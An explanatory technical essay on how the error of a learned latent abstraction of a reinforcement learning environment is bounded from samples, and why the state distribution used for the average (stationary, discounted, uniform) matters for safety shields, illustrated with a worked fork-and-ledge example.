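# Estimating the error of a learned abstraction from samples, and the state distribution behind the estimate

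## Abstractions, shields and the example used throughout

A learned abstraction is a small model of a larger environment, built from data by a program. Engineers use such models to check the safety of reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns how to behave by trying actions and collecting rewards. The real environment is usually too large or too poorly understood to calculate how often the agent will come to harm in it, but the calculation is routine in a small model. The result applies to the real environment only as far as the two resemble each other, so engineers also need to estimate the model's error. They usually do this from runs of a single agent behaving in a single way, which gives an average over the situations that agent meets. This average can be tiny even when the model is badly wrong about a situation the agent seldom meets.

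### Environments, policies and properties

The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. That distribution depends only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a city grid. The grid cells are the states and the compass directions are the actions. A south-west wind sometimes pushes a drone heading north into the cell to the north-east.

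A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The drone's policy might be to fly north from a certain cell with probability 0.9 and east with probability 0.1. Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now.

Reachability and safety properties describe whole runs. A reachability property holds if the run enters a given set of states, as when the drone gets to the customer's roof. A safety property holds if the run never enters a set of bad states, as when the drone never hits a building. The probability of staying safe is therefore 1 minus the probability of reaching a bad state, so the same method can calculate both. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues,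 2026) defines a safety property more broadly, as one whose every violation is certain after some finite part of the run, whatever happens later. "Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property under this definition, because 30 minutes without a delivery violates it. Adding a clock to the state makes a missed deadline another bad state to avoid.

Discounting applies to these properties too. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) gives an event less value the later it happens, and this value approaches the event's undiscounted probability as γ approaches 1.

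### Why people learn the model

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM, Storm and Modest compute the probability that an MDP satisfies such a property. They need the full MDP, including every transition probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the key limitation of the technique, since these probabilities are unknown in typical reinforcement learning. Often there is no finite list of states either. For example, a real drone's position and velocity vary continuously.

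The size of the state space is a further obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but they expect real applications to need far more. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that their program, Tempest, is limited to small state spaces for now because it works from an explicit list of states.

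The traditional solution is for an engineer to write a smaller model by hand, keeping only what affects safety. For the drone, the model can leave out the air temperature and the delivery address. The engineer also writes a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the small model. Pranger and Könighofer count this modelling work among the main reasons why few people in reinforcement learning use shields. The work also requires the engineer to understand the environment, which reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shielding in unknown environments, describes a shift in recent work towards estimating the dynamics from experience.

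In the learned version, a program fits both the small MDP and the translation to data. The small MDP is called the latent model, and the translation is a map φ from real states to latent states. Positions 3.1 and 3.2 metres from a wall might both map to a latent state meaning "near the wall". Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez trained a neural network on runs of an existing policy to learn φ, the latent transition probabilities and a simplified copy of the policy at the same time. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) dropped the copying step and trained the policy on latent states from the start. In both cases, the policy can control the real agent, because φ maps the current real state to a latent state and the policy picks an action for it. Because the latent model is finite and explicit, a model checker can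 analyse it.

For a given real state and action, the environment gives a distribution over real next states, which φ maps to a distribution over latent states. The latent model gives its own distribution over latent states. The gap between the two is usually measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the drone drifts off course with probability 0.2 and the model gives 0.1, the probabilities of drifting and of holding course each differ by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The transition loss is the average of this distance over states and actions.

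Since the real distribution is unknown, any such average has to be estimated from samples, which may be unrepresentative. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") statement guarantees that the estimate lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, if the procedure returns 0.30, we conclude that the true value lies between 0.29 and 0.31. The probability that the procedure leads to a wrong conclusion is at most one in twenty.

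### From a model to a shield

A shield blocks actions whose computed risk of breaking a safety property is too high. When the drone is beside a building, for example, the shield might allow it to fly west but not east. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if necessary.

The computation works backwards from failure, starting with the value 1 for every unsafe state and 0 for every other state. For each state that is not unsafe, each round computes the expected value of the next state under each action and keeps the smallest result. After h rounds, the value of a state is the lowest probability of failure within h steps that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose the drone is in a cell with buildings to the east and north-east, it can only fly north or east, and the wind diverts it with probability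 0.05. Flying east is certain to end in a crash, while flying north ends in one only if the wind diverts the drone. The first round therefore gives the cell the value 0.05, and the next round uses that value to update the cells around it.

The risk of an action follows directly:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the model's transition probability and m(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of failure over the steps that remain. The shield permits the action if this risk is at or below a threshold. Sometimes no action passes. Tempest's pre-shield then permits the least risky one, and the shield of Brorholt and colleagues permits every action within a set margin of the safest.

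Designers usually choose a finite horizon. If every step carries the same small chance of a mishap, one will eventually happen, so a shield with an infinite horizon would have to block nearly everything. When the horizon is infinite, the rounds approach the true risk from below, so stopping early understates it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses variants of the procedure that give an upper bound on the risk.

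Könighofer and colleagues show the effect of the threshold with a drone trained in a windy grid with a horizon of 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little further from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them.

A threshold on each action is weaker than a limit on the whole run. In an example from the same article, an agent takes four steps and at each one chooses between an action that fails with probability 0.1 and one that never fails. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1. The risky action passes the test at every step, since the agent could choose the safe action from then on, but an agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove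 in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in general, no shield can both keep every policy within the overall limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Shields that track how much of the allowed risk remains do enforce the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall built one for environments whose safety-relevant probabilities are known.

All these guarantees hold in the model, and they carry over to the real environment only if the model's probabilities are right. Könighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly labels a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Some designers represent this uncertainty with an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain ranges. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, the data place the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates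 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it. A shield built on a single best estimate does not account for this uncertainty, and in the 2026 experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, such shields sometimes broke the safety limit.

### What the labels settle

States carry labels, such as "crashed" or "at the goal", which the model can get right by construction. The 2021 paper by Delgrange and colleagues assumes that φ preserves these labels, meaning that a real state and its latent state always have the same ones. A crashed drone therefore never shares a latent state with a flying one. The 2024 paper by Delgrange and colleagues makes the equivalent assumption for target states and bad states. The assumption is easy to satisfy if the program can read the labels of real states, because it can copy them into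 the latent state using one bit per label, and the neural network doesn't have to learn them.

The assumption that φ merges only states with the same labels makes it possible to recognise a failure once it has happened. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish unsafe states, in which the violation has occurred, from dangerous ones, from which the agent can no longer keep the risk of a violation acceptably low. Unsafe states are labelled, but dangerous states are found by the backward computation, which uses transition probabilities that are only estimates in a learned model. A spot at the edge of a cliff and a spot in the middle of a field have the same labels, since nobody has fallen at either of them. φ may therefore map both to the same latent state without breaking the assumption, and the model will then give them the same chance of a fall. Adding a label for "edge of a cliff" would prevent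 this particular mistake, but only if someone already knew that the edge was dangerous.

### The fork and the ledge

A small invented example has just this fault. An agent crosses the same stretch of country again and again. Every episode lasts ten steps, including the reset that takes the agent back to the start. Once per episode the agent comes to a fork, where its policy takes the main road with probability 0.99 and a narrow ledge with probability 0.01. It spends one step on whichever it chose. On the main road, there is a 5% chance that the next step brings a collision. On the ledge, there is a 50% chance that it brings a fall. Everything else is deterministic. An agent that has collided or fallen waits for the reset, so a failed episode is as long as a successful one. (The state includes the number of the step, which makes the length of the wait predictable from the state alone.)

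The latent model matches all of this except the chance of a fall, which is 0 in the model because φ treats the ledge as ordinary ground, where nobody falls. The model's collision risk is correct, at 5%. Its labels are also correct, since "collided" and "fallen" count as failures, as they do in reality, and standing on a ledge does not.

Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that episodes joined by resets form one endless process with a unique stationary distribution, in which a state's share of the agent's time is 1 divided by the average number of steps between visits. The agent is at the fork every ten steps, so the fork's share is 0.1. It takes the ledge in one episode out of a hundred on average, or once in 1,000 steps, so the ledge's share is 0.001. The main road, taken in the other episodes, has a share of 0.099. These are long-run shares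 of time, not probabilities of finding the agent in a place at a particular late step, because with episodes of exactly ten steps the agent is either certain to be at the fork at a given step or certain not to be.

| Place | Chance of a visit per episode | Long-run share of time | Real chance of failure at the next step | Same chance in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
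| Main road | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ledge | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 |

An episode can fail in two ways, and the real failure rate is the sum of their probabilities: 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0495 + 0.005 = 0.0545, or 5.45%. In the model the second term is 0, so the predicted rate is 4.95%.

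## Average error and worst-case error

The latent model in the example is wrong only about the ledge. Whether it counts as a good model depends on how the errors in different places are combined into a single number. An average gives the ledge little weight because the agent spends only one step in a thousand there, whereas the maximum error is simply the error at the ledge.

### Local and global losses

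For a single state s and action a, the reward error is the absolute difference between the real reward R(s, a) and the model's reward R̄(φ(s), a). The transition error is a distance D between the real distribution over the next latent state after applying φ, φP(· | s, a), and the model's distribution, P̄(· | φ(s), a).

A local loss is the average of these errors over a stated distribution ξ of states and actions:

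L_R = E_ξ |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = E_ξ D(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

Here L_R is the reward loss, L_P is the transition loss, and E_ξ is the average over states s and actions a drawn from ξ. Usually ξ is the stationary distribution of a policy, so the weight of a state and action is the long-run fraction of time spent in that state multiplied by the policy's probability of taking that action there. An action that the policy never takes has weight 0, so the model's errors on it don't affect the loss.

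A global loss replaces the average with the supremum of the error over all states and actions, which is the smallest number that no error exceeds. With finitely many states and actions, the supremum is the largest error. A global loss does not depend on ξ or the policy.

The model gives a fall from the ledge a probability of 0 instead of 0.5, so the total variation distance on the ledge is 0.5. The distance is 0 everywhere else, and the ledge accounts for 0.001 of the time, so the local transition loss is 0.0005. The global transition loss is 0.5, a thousand times as large.

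The right choice of D depends on the latent space. For continuous latent states, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The work of moving some probability is its amount times the distance it moves. Suppose a drone is certain to end up 3.1 metres from a wall and the model predicts 3.2 metres with certainty. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the total variation distance is 1 because the two distributions have no outcome in common. The total variation distance would also be 1 if the model had put the drone on the far side of the city.

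Discrete latent states often have no natural measure of nearness, and the usual convention is to set the distance between any two different states to 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions then equals the total variation distance, because both are the smallest amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

### Where the losses come from

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, defined both kinds of loss and gave the first theoretical analysis of them for latent models. They wanted agents that play Atari games from the screen to learn better internal representations, and were not working on safety. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, but a Pong player needs only the positions and velocities of three objects.

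Their first results use global losses, and they credit Asadi and colleagues with a similar bound from 2018 for models that keep the original states. They then turned to local losses because in large tasks there is often no data from much of the state space. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents struggle to get far enough to see most of the rooms. They also doubted that a model of limited size should use its capacity to describe everything. In a footnote to their main local result, they warn that the model's values may be inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits, which is the problem with the ledge.

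In their experiments, Gelada and colleagues assumed that both the environment and the model were deterministic. The Wasserstein distance is then just the distance between the actual next latent state and the predicted one, which is easy to compute. This simplification does not apply to stochastic environments, such as a drone flying in gusty wind. A probabilistic model checker also needs a finite set of latent states, not a continuous space.

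In their 2021 paper, Delgrange and colleagues removed both limits. They extended the local losses to discrete latent models and to environments with random transitions, and showed how to estimate them from data. They also derived bounds for reachability, whereas the earlier work had dealt only with rewards. The reachability bounds make the losses relevant to shields.

### From one-step errors to an error in a probability

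A transition loss measures error in single steps, but an engineer wants to know how far the model's probability of failure is from the real one. A short derivation relates the loss to this difference.

The property needs a little care first. Since resets join the episodes into one endless process, an agent with any chance of failing will fail sooner or later. Delgrange and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, therefore recommend looking at what happens before the episode ends. Let V(s) be the discounted probability that the agent, starting from s, fails before the next reset. A failure k steps away counts as γᵏ. Let V̄(φ(s)) be the same quantity in the latent model. Both are for the same policy, which looks only at the latent state. The value gap at s is

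g(s) = |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))|.

If the agent has already failed in s, both values are 1, and at a reset both are 0. The gap is 0 in either case, provided that φ preserves the labels. In every other state, nothing has been decided yet, and the value is γ times the expected value one step later:

V(s) = γ E[V(s′)]

V̄(φ(s)) = γ Ē[V̄(z)]

E averages over the real next state s′, and Ē averages over the next latent state z according to the model.

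The two right-hand sides can differ because the model has the wrong value for the next state, or because it has the wrong probabilities for which state comes next. Adding and subtracting E[V̄(φ(s′))], the model's values weighted by the real probabilities, separates these causes:

V(s) − V̄(φ(s)) = γ (E[V(s′)] − E[V̄(φ(s′))]) + γ (E[V̄(φ(s′))] − Ē[V̄(z)]).

The difference in the first bracket is at most the expected gap at the next state, E[g(s′)]. The second bracket compares the average of a single function, V̄, under two distributions. Because V̄ lies between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions. Write e(s) for this distance, averaged over the actions that the policy takes in s. Then

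g(s) ≤ γ e(s) + γ E[g(s′)].

In words, the gap at a state is at most γ times the one-step error there plus γ times the expected gap at the next state. Now average both sides over ξ. The average of e(s) is the transition loss, so

E_ξ[g(s)] ≤ γ L_P + γ E_ξ[E[g(s′)]].

The last term draws a state from ξ, takes one step and looks at the gap in the new state. If ξ is the stationary distribution of the policy, the new state has the distribution ξ as well, because a stationary distribution is one that a step leaves unchanged. The last term is therefore γ times the left-hand side:

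E_ξ[g(s)] ≤ γ L_P + γ E_ξ[g(s)].

Moving it to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the average bound:

E_ξ[g(s)] ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ).

The argument up to the averaging holds for any distribution, but replacing s′ by s depends on which distribution is used. Delgrange and colleagues justify this step in the proofs of their 2021 paper with the words "by the stationary property". In the example, the step fails for a distribution that puts all its weight on the fork. The model is exactly right about the fork, so the loss is 0 and the formula would give a gap of 0. The real gap at the fork is 0.99² × 0.01 × 0.5, about 0.0049, because the model is wrong about the ledge, and the agent's next step is onto the ledge one time in a hundred. The average leaves out this error because it includes only the fork.

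A bound still exists for a distribution μ that is not stationary, but it also depends on the loss under later distributions. The agent's state has distribution μ₁ after one step, μ₂ after two steps, and so on. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives γ times the loss under μ, plus γ² times the loss under μ₁, plus γ³ times the loss under μ₂, continuing for every later step. A small loss under μ does not guarantee a small loss under the later distributions. The same problem arises when the data come from one policy but the bound is needed for another, as happens once a shield starts blocking actions.

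### How loose the average bound is

With γ = 0.99, the average bound in the example is 0.99 × 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.0495. The true average gap is less than 0.005, about a tenth of the bound.

On the ledge, the gap is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Multiplied by the ledge's share of time, 0.001, it adds 0.000495 to the average. At the fork the gap is about a hundred times smaller, since the agent rarely takes the ledge, but the agent is at the fork a hundred times as often, so the fork adds almost the same amount. So does each earlier step of the episode, with a factor of 0.99 for every step back. There are only ten steps in an episode, so the total is below 0.00495. The bound adds the same series without stopping:

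0.000495 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.0495.

The derivation does not account for resets, which cut the series short. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound in effect allows an error to affect about a hundred earlier steps, ten times the length of an episode. This source of slack would mostly disappear in a task with episodes of several hundred steps.

Delgrange and colleagues (2021) prove the bound for a bisimulation distance, which covers many properties at once, so in this respect the bound is stronger than the derivation suggests. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and, whatever the agent does, the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Gelada and colleagues illustrate this with two screens of the game Asteroids that differ only in the colours of the rocks. The bisimulation distance measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. When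 it is based on labels, it equals the largest difference between the two states' values over a family of discounted properties, including reachability.

This largest difference between a real state and its latent state also averages at most γL_P/(1 − γ). The bound therefore already covers any other property in the family that an engineer thinks of after training the model. Gelada and colleagues had proved a result of this type only for global losses and speculated that a local one should exist.

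### Rewards

The derivation changes in two places when the quantity of interest is the total discounted reward. The reward error now appears at every step. And the model's values no longer lie between 0 and 1, so a mistake about which state comes next can cost more than 1. If K is the largest amount by which the model's value can differ between two latent states, the result is

E_ξ[g(s)] ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ).

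The published versions also average over actions, using the value of taking an action and then following the policy. In a discrete latent space, a safe choice for K is 2R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward in the model, because total reward always lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). With rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 and γ = 0.99, K is 100. If the model has no reward error and a transition loss of 0.0005, the bound is 4.95. Total reward can range from −50 to 50, so this is the same fraction of the possible range as the bound of 0.0495.

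In a continuous latent space with the Wasserstein distance, K is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the model's value can change per unit of distance between latent states. Gelada and colleagues obtain this limit by assuming that the futures of two nearby latent states move apart more slowly than discounting shrinks the difference. They describe this as a relatively strong assumption in practice. Reachability in a discrete latent model does not need this assumption, which makes it easier to build a shield.

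### A bound for one state

So far the bound concerns an average over states, while a shield has to decide about the state the agent is in. Since no gap is negative, the contribution of one state, ξ(s) · g(s), cannot be larger than the whole average. Dividing by ξ(s) gives

g(s) ≤ γ L_P / (ξ(s)(1 − γ)).

For the ledge, the bound is 0.0495 / 0.001 = 49.5. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound is uninformative. In the example, the bound drops below 1 only for states that take up more than 4.95% of the agent's time. The fork, with a share of 0.1, has a bound of 0.495, and the main road has a bound of 0.5.

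The original results state this for pairs of states. According to the 2021 paper by Delgrange and colleagues, if φ maps s₁ and s₂ to the same latent state, their real values differ by at most

γ L_P / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)).

The theorem is meant to show that φ merges only states that behave alike. Like a similar theorem by Gelada and colleagues, it divides by how often the policy visits each state, so it gives real assurance for pairs of states that the agent visits often. But φ also merges the ledge with a stretch of ordinary ground, and for that pair the ledge's term alone is 49.5. If nothing can go wrong on the ordinary ground, the values of the two states differ by 0.495, which is consistent with the theorem.

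In a continuous space the formula is undefined, because it divides by ξ(s), which is 0 for every state. For example, the probability that a drone is exactly 3.1 metres from a wall is 0, as it is for any other exact position. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) points this out and offers a replacement that holds with high probability over states drawn from ξ instead of for each state.

For a single state and an unchanged policy, the idea reduces to Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has average m can exceed ε at most a fraction m/ε of the time. The agent therefore spends at most a fraction

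γ L_P / (ε(1 − γ))

of its time in states where the gap exceeds ε. The theorem in the 2025 paper concerns the values of two states, and its version of this fraction is four times as large, which is what one gets by allowing each state half of ε and adding the two chances of failure. (It also covers limited changes of policy.)

In the example with ε = 0.1, the bound implies that the agent spends at most 49.5% of its time in states with a gap above 0.1. The true figure is 0.1%, all of it on the ledge. This version of the bound works in any space, but it doesn't identify which states have large gaps, so a designer who learns that the model is accurate 99.9% of the time still doesn't know whether the remaining 0.1% is at the edge of a cliff.

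A designer interested in a particular region, such as all positions within a metre of the edge, can also avoid the problem, because the region can have a positive share of time even though each point in it has none. Dividing the average bound by the region's share gives a bound on the average gap inside it. For a region with a share of 0.001, however, this bound is again 49.5 in this example.

### A bound for the start of an episode

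One state is never rare. Every episode begins at the start, so its share of the agent's time is 1 divided by the average episode length. This is also the share of the reset state, ξ(reset). The 2024 paper by Delgrange and colleagues uses it to bound the gap in the value of the whole task:

|V(start) − V̄(start)| ≤ L_P / (ξ(reset)(1 − γ)).

The numerator has no factor γ because the proof applies the average bound at the reset, one step before the start. Values at the reset are γ times those at the start, so the two factors of γ cancel. If there are several possible starts, V(start) is the average over them.

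This is the most useful of the local bounds for checking a policy, because the probability that an agent fails in an episode is measured from the start of the episode. In the example, the average episode length is 10, so the bound is 10 × 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. The undiscounted gap is only 0.005, or half a percentage point, since the real failure rate is 5.45% and the predicted rate is 4.95%.

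Part of the slack comes from the infinite series behind the average bound. The rest comes from dividing by ξ(reset), which allows for the start state to account for the entire average gap, even though other states on the way to the ledge account for much of it.

A smaller discount factor makes all these bounds tighter, at a price:

| γ | Average bound | Start-state bound | Bound at the ledge | Value of a certain failure eight steps away |
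|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.0495 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.4995 | 5 | 499.5 | 0.99 |

With γ = 0.9, the start-state bound is a reasonably small 0.05, but a failure that is certain to happen in eight steps counts as only 0.43 of a failure. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the real probability, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit. The bounds are therefore weakest for the plain probability of an accident, which is what people usually care about. Training a slightly better model doesn't help much, because going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 requires a loss ten times smaller to keep the same start-state bound.

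### The worst case

The global version of the derivation is shorter. Let G be the largest gap in any state, and let L_max be the global transition loss. The expected gap at the next state is at most G, whichever state that turns out to be, so

G ≤ γ L_max + γ G, and therefore G ≤ γ L_max / (1 − γ).

The bound holds in every state and for every policy that acts on latent states, even if a shield blocks some of the policy's actions, as long as the shield's decisions depend only on the latent state. It involves no average, and the proof doesn't use a stationary distribution. Gelada and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards. They also show that when both global losses are 0, φ never merges two states whose values differ under a policy that acts on latent states (in the continuous case, one whose values satisfy the Lipschitz condition).

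In the example L_max is 0.5, which gives a bound of 49.5 in every state. This equals the local bound at the ledge because the ledge has all of the error, so dividing the local loss by the ledge's share gives back the error there, 0.0005 / 0.001 = 0.5. Both bounds are too large to constrain a probability. But an engineer who knew only the local loss of 0.0005 might well trust this model on every path, while one who knew the global loss would not.

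A model with a global loss of 0.0005 would have a gap of at most 0.0495 in every state, including the ledge, and its probability of a fall there could be wrong by at most 0.0005. But the model in the example, which has no falls at all, can have a local loss of the same size.

The 2021 paper by Delgrange and colleagues describes bounds based on global losses as interesting in theory but often infeasible to measure in practice, and the 2025 paper by Delgrange and colleagues calls global constraints intractable for agents with high-dimensional inputs such as images. Running the agent provides samples for a local loss with almost no extra work, because an agent following its policy visits states in roughly the right proportions. But a global loss requires evidence about every action in every state, including those the policy was trained to avoid.

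## Which distribution the average is taken over

The model in the example has a local loss of 0.0005 because the agent spends one step in a thousand on the ledge. That is the long-run share for one policy in a task with resets. Researchers also average the error over other distributions, which can give the same model a very different loss and support different conclusions about its values.

### Five ways to weight the states

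In the table below, Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps, M(s, s′) is the probability that it moves from s to s′ in one step under its policy, and L is the transition loss under the distribution in each row. A replay buffer is a store of past transitions that a training program draws its examples from.

| Distribution | Weight | What counts most | How to sample it | What a loss of L guarantees |
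|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | ξ(s′) = Σ ξ(s) M(s, s′) | States the agent is often in over the long run | Run the policy for a long time | An average gap of at most γL/(1 − γ) |
| Discounted visitation | (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) | States soon after the start | Run from the start, stop at each state with probability 1 − γ, and keep the last state | A start-state gap of at most γL/(1 − γ) |
| Finite-horizon visitation | (1/H) Σ Pr(sₜ = s), for t from 0 to H − 1 | States common in the first H steps | Run H steps from the start and pick one at random | A gap of at most HL in the probability of failing within H steps |
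| Replay buffer | Copies of (s, a) in the buffer, divided by its size | Whatever the agent did during training | Pick a stored transition at random | Nothing, unless the buffer covers the policy's own visits |
| Uniform | 1/n for each of the n state-action pairs | No pair more than another | Put a simulator in a random state and take a random action | A gap of at most γnL/(1 − γ) in every state |

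A uniform average gives the ledge as much weight as the main road, but the weight of each pair shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If the ledge is one of 1,000 pairs, the loss is again 0.0005, and with a million pairs it is 0.0000005. The factor n in the bound cancels this shrinkage and gives the worst-case bound of 49.5 again.

Uniform sampling also requires a simulator that an engineer can set to any state. Taking random actions from the usual start does not sample states uniformly. If reaching a state requires twenty particular choices between two actions, an agent that acts at random gets there about once in a million episodes.

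### Discounted visits and the start state

The discounted visitation distribution bounds the gap at the start directly, with no division by the start state's share of time. The proof uses the same split as before, but keeps the sign of the gap. Let Δ(s) = V(s) − V̄(φ(s)). In any state where the episode is still undecided,

Δ(s) = γ m(s) + γ E[Δ(s′)],

where m(s) is the error that comes from the model's wrong probabilities for the next latent state. Its size is at most e(s), the one-step total variation distance. Moving the last term to the left gives

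Δ(s) − γ E[Δ(s′)] = γ m(s).

Now write this equation for every step of a run from the start, multiply the one for step t by γᵗ, average over runs and add them all up. The left-hand sides become

Δ(s₀) − γΔ(s₁) + γΔ(s₁) − γ²Δ(s₂) + γ²Δ(s₂) − …

Everything after the first term cancels, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It stops when the agent fails or the episode ends, because the gap there is 0. The result is

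Δ(start) = γ E[m(s₀)] + γ² E[m(s₁)] + γ³ E[m(s₂)] + …

Apart from a factor of 1 − γ, the powers of γ are the weights of the discounted visitation distribution. Replacing each m by the larger quantity e therefore gives

|V(start) − V̄(start)| ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ),

with L_P averaged over discounted visits. (The distribution also includes steps after a failure or a reset, which can only make the right-hand side larger.)

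Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) states it for total reward, assuming that the model predicts full states and the rewards are known. Because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), the error grows in proportion to the effective length of the task. According to Jiang, this is the best one can hope for in general from single-step data.

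To apply the lemma to the example, suppose the fork is five steps after the start and the ledge is six steps after the start. With γ = 0.99 and visits counted across resets, the ledge has a weight of about 0.00098. The loss is 0.00049 and the bound is 0.049, whereas the start-state bound based on the stationary distribution was 0.5. If the sum stops at the first reset, it equals the real discounted gap, 0.0047. The two match here because the model in this example is wrong in only one place.

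The same sum works without discounting over a fixed number of steps. The real and predicted probabilities of failing within H steps differ by at most the expected total of e over those steps, which is H times the finite-horizon loss. For a ten-step episode, this bound is 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005, which equals the difference between the real and predicted failure rates. This version suits finite-horizon shields, which also use undiscounted probabilities.

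Discounting gives late states little weight. With γ = 0.99, a state that the agent reaches after 500 steps has 0.7% of the weight of the start. The bound still holds because the value discounts a crash at that point just as heavily. But a small loss is poor evidence that the abstraction is accurate near the end of a long flight.

One way to sample discounted visits is to stop each run at random and keep only the last state, which takes 100 steps per sample on average when γ = 0.99. Keeping every state and weighting it by γᵗ takes fewer steps. Huang points out that many training algorithms instead treat a state from an ordinary run as a sample of discounted visits, which makes it a biased sample.

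The discounted visitation distribution is the stationary distribution of a modified environment in which every step has a probability of 1 − γ of sending the agent back to the start, as Delgrange and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. They expect their results for stationary distributions to carry over with little effort.

### Why resets give one stationary distribution

The bounds based on ξ assume that a unique stationary distribution exists. The usual way to ensure this is to assume that the environment is ergodic. In the 2021 paper by Delgrange and colleagues, ergodic means that, under every policy, the agent can reach any state from any other, and its state distribution converges to the same ξ wherever it starts.

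Huang argues that episodic tasks can have a stationary distribution because training continues after each episode ends. Many researchers thought that stationary distributions had no useful role in these tasks, since every episode ends. Every state that occurs in an episode can be reached from the start, and every episode leads back to the start, so the agent can get from any state to any other by finishing its episode and trying again, perhaps many times. If episodes have a finite average length, the average time between resets is also finite, and standard Markov chain theory then gives a unique stationary distribution.

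The average episode length must be finite under every policy. A time limit guarantees this. Without one, pole balancing doesn't meet the condition, because a good enough policy never drops the pole. Huang's proof also assumes a countable state space, but Delgrange and colleagues cite it in work on environments with continuous states.

The distribution at a single late step converges only if the process is also aperiodic, meaning that the possible times between visits to a state have no common divisor above 1. The example is periodic because every episode lasts exactly ten steps. Averages over a long run still converge to the share of time spent in each state, but waiting a long time and then recording one state would not be a valid way to sample.

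Resets also allow a tighter bound than the published one for the start state. With resets, a state's stationary share is its expected number of visits per episode divided by the average episode length. The expected total error in an episode is therefore the average length times the stationary loss. By the telescoping argument without discounting, this total limits the gap in the probability of failing before the reset:

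|gap at the start| ≤ average episode length × L_P.

This is again 0.005 in the example. The start-state bound in the 2024 paper by Delgrange and colleagues has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, because its proof uses the average gap over the endless process. That factor is unnecessary for failure before the reset.

### A crash with no reset

Suppose a drone has a 1% chance of crashing at every step, and nobody retrieves it afterwards. It will eventually crash and stay crashed, so the long-run share of time is 1 for the crashed state and 0 for every flying state.

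Suppose a latent model predicts that a flying drone never crashes and a crashed drone stays where it is. The model is right about the crashed state, which is the only state with any weight, so its stationary loss is 0. The average bound then gives an average gap of 0. This is correct, since a crashed drone has a failure probability of 1 in both the model and the environment, but it doesn't reflect the model's error about flying. The start-state bound doesn't help either, because the drone never returns to the start and the formula would divide by 0.

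Discounted visitation handles this case well. With γ = 0.99, the flying states have about half of the weight. The model's error in each of them is 0.01, so the loss is about 0.005 and the simulation lemma gives a bound of 0.4975. The bound equals the true discounted probability of a crash, which the model predicts to be 0.

Relaunching the drone after every crash also solves the problem. The drone then spends about 99% of its steps flying, and the stationary loss rises from 0 to 0.0099.

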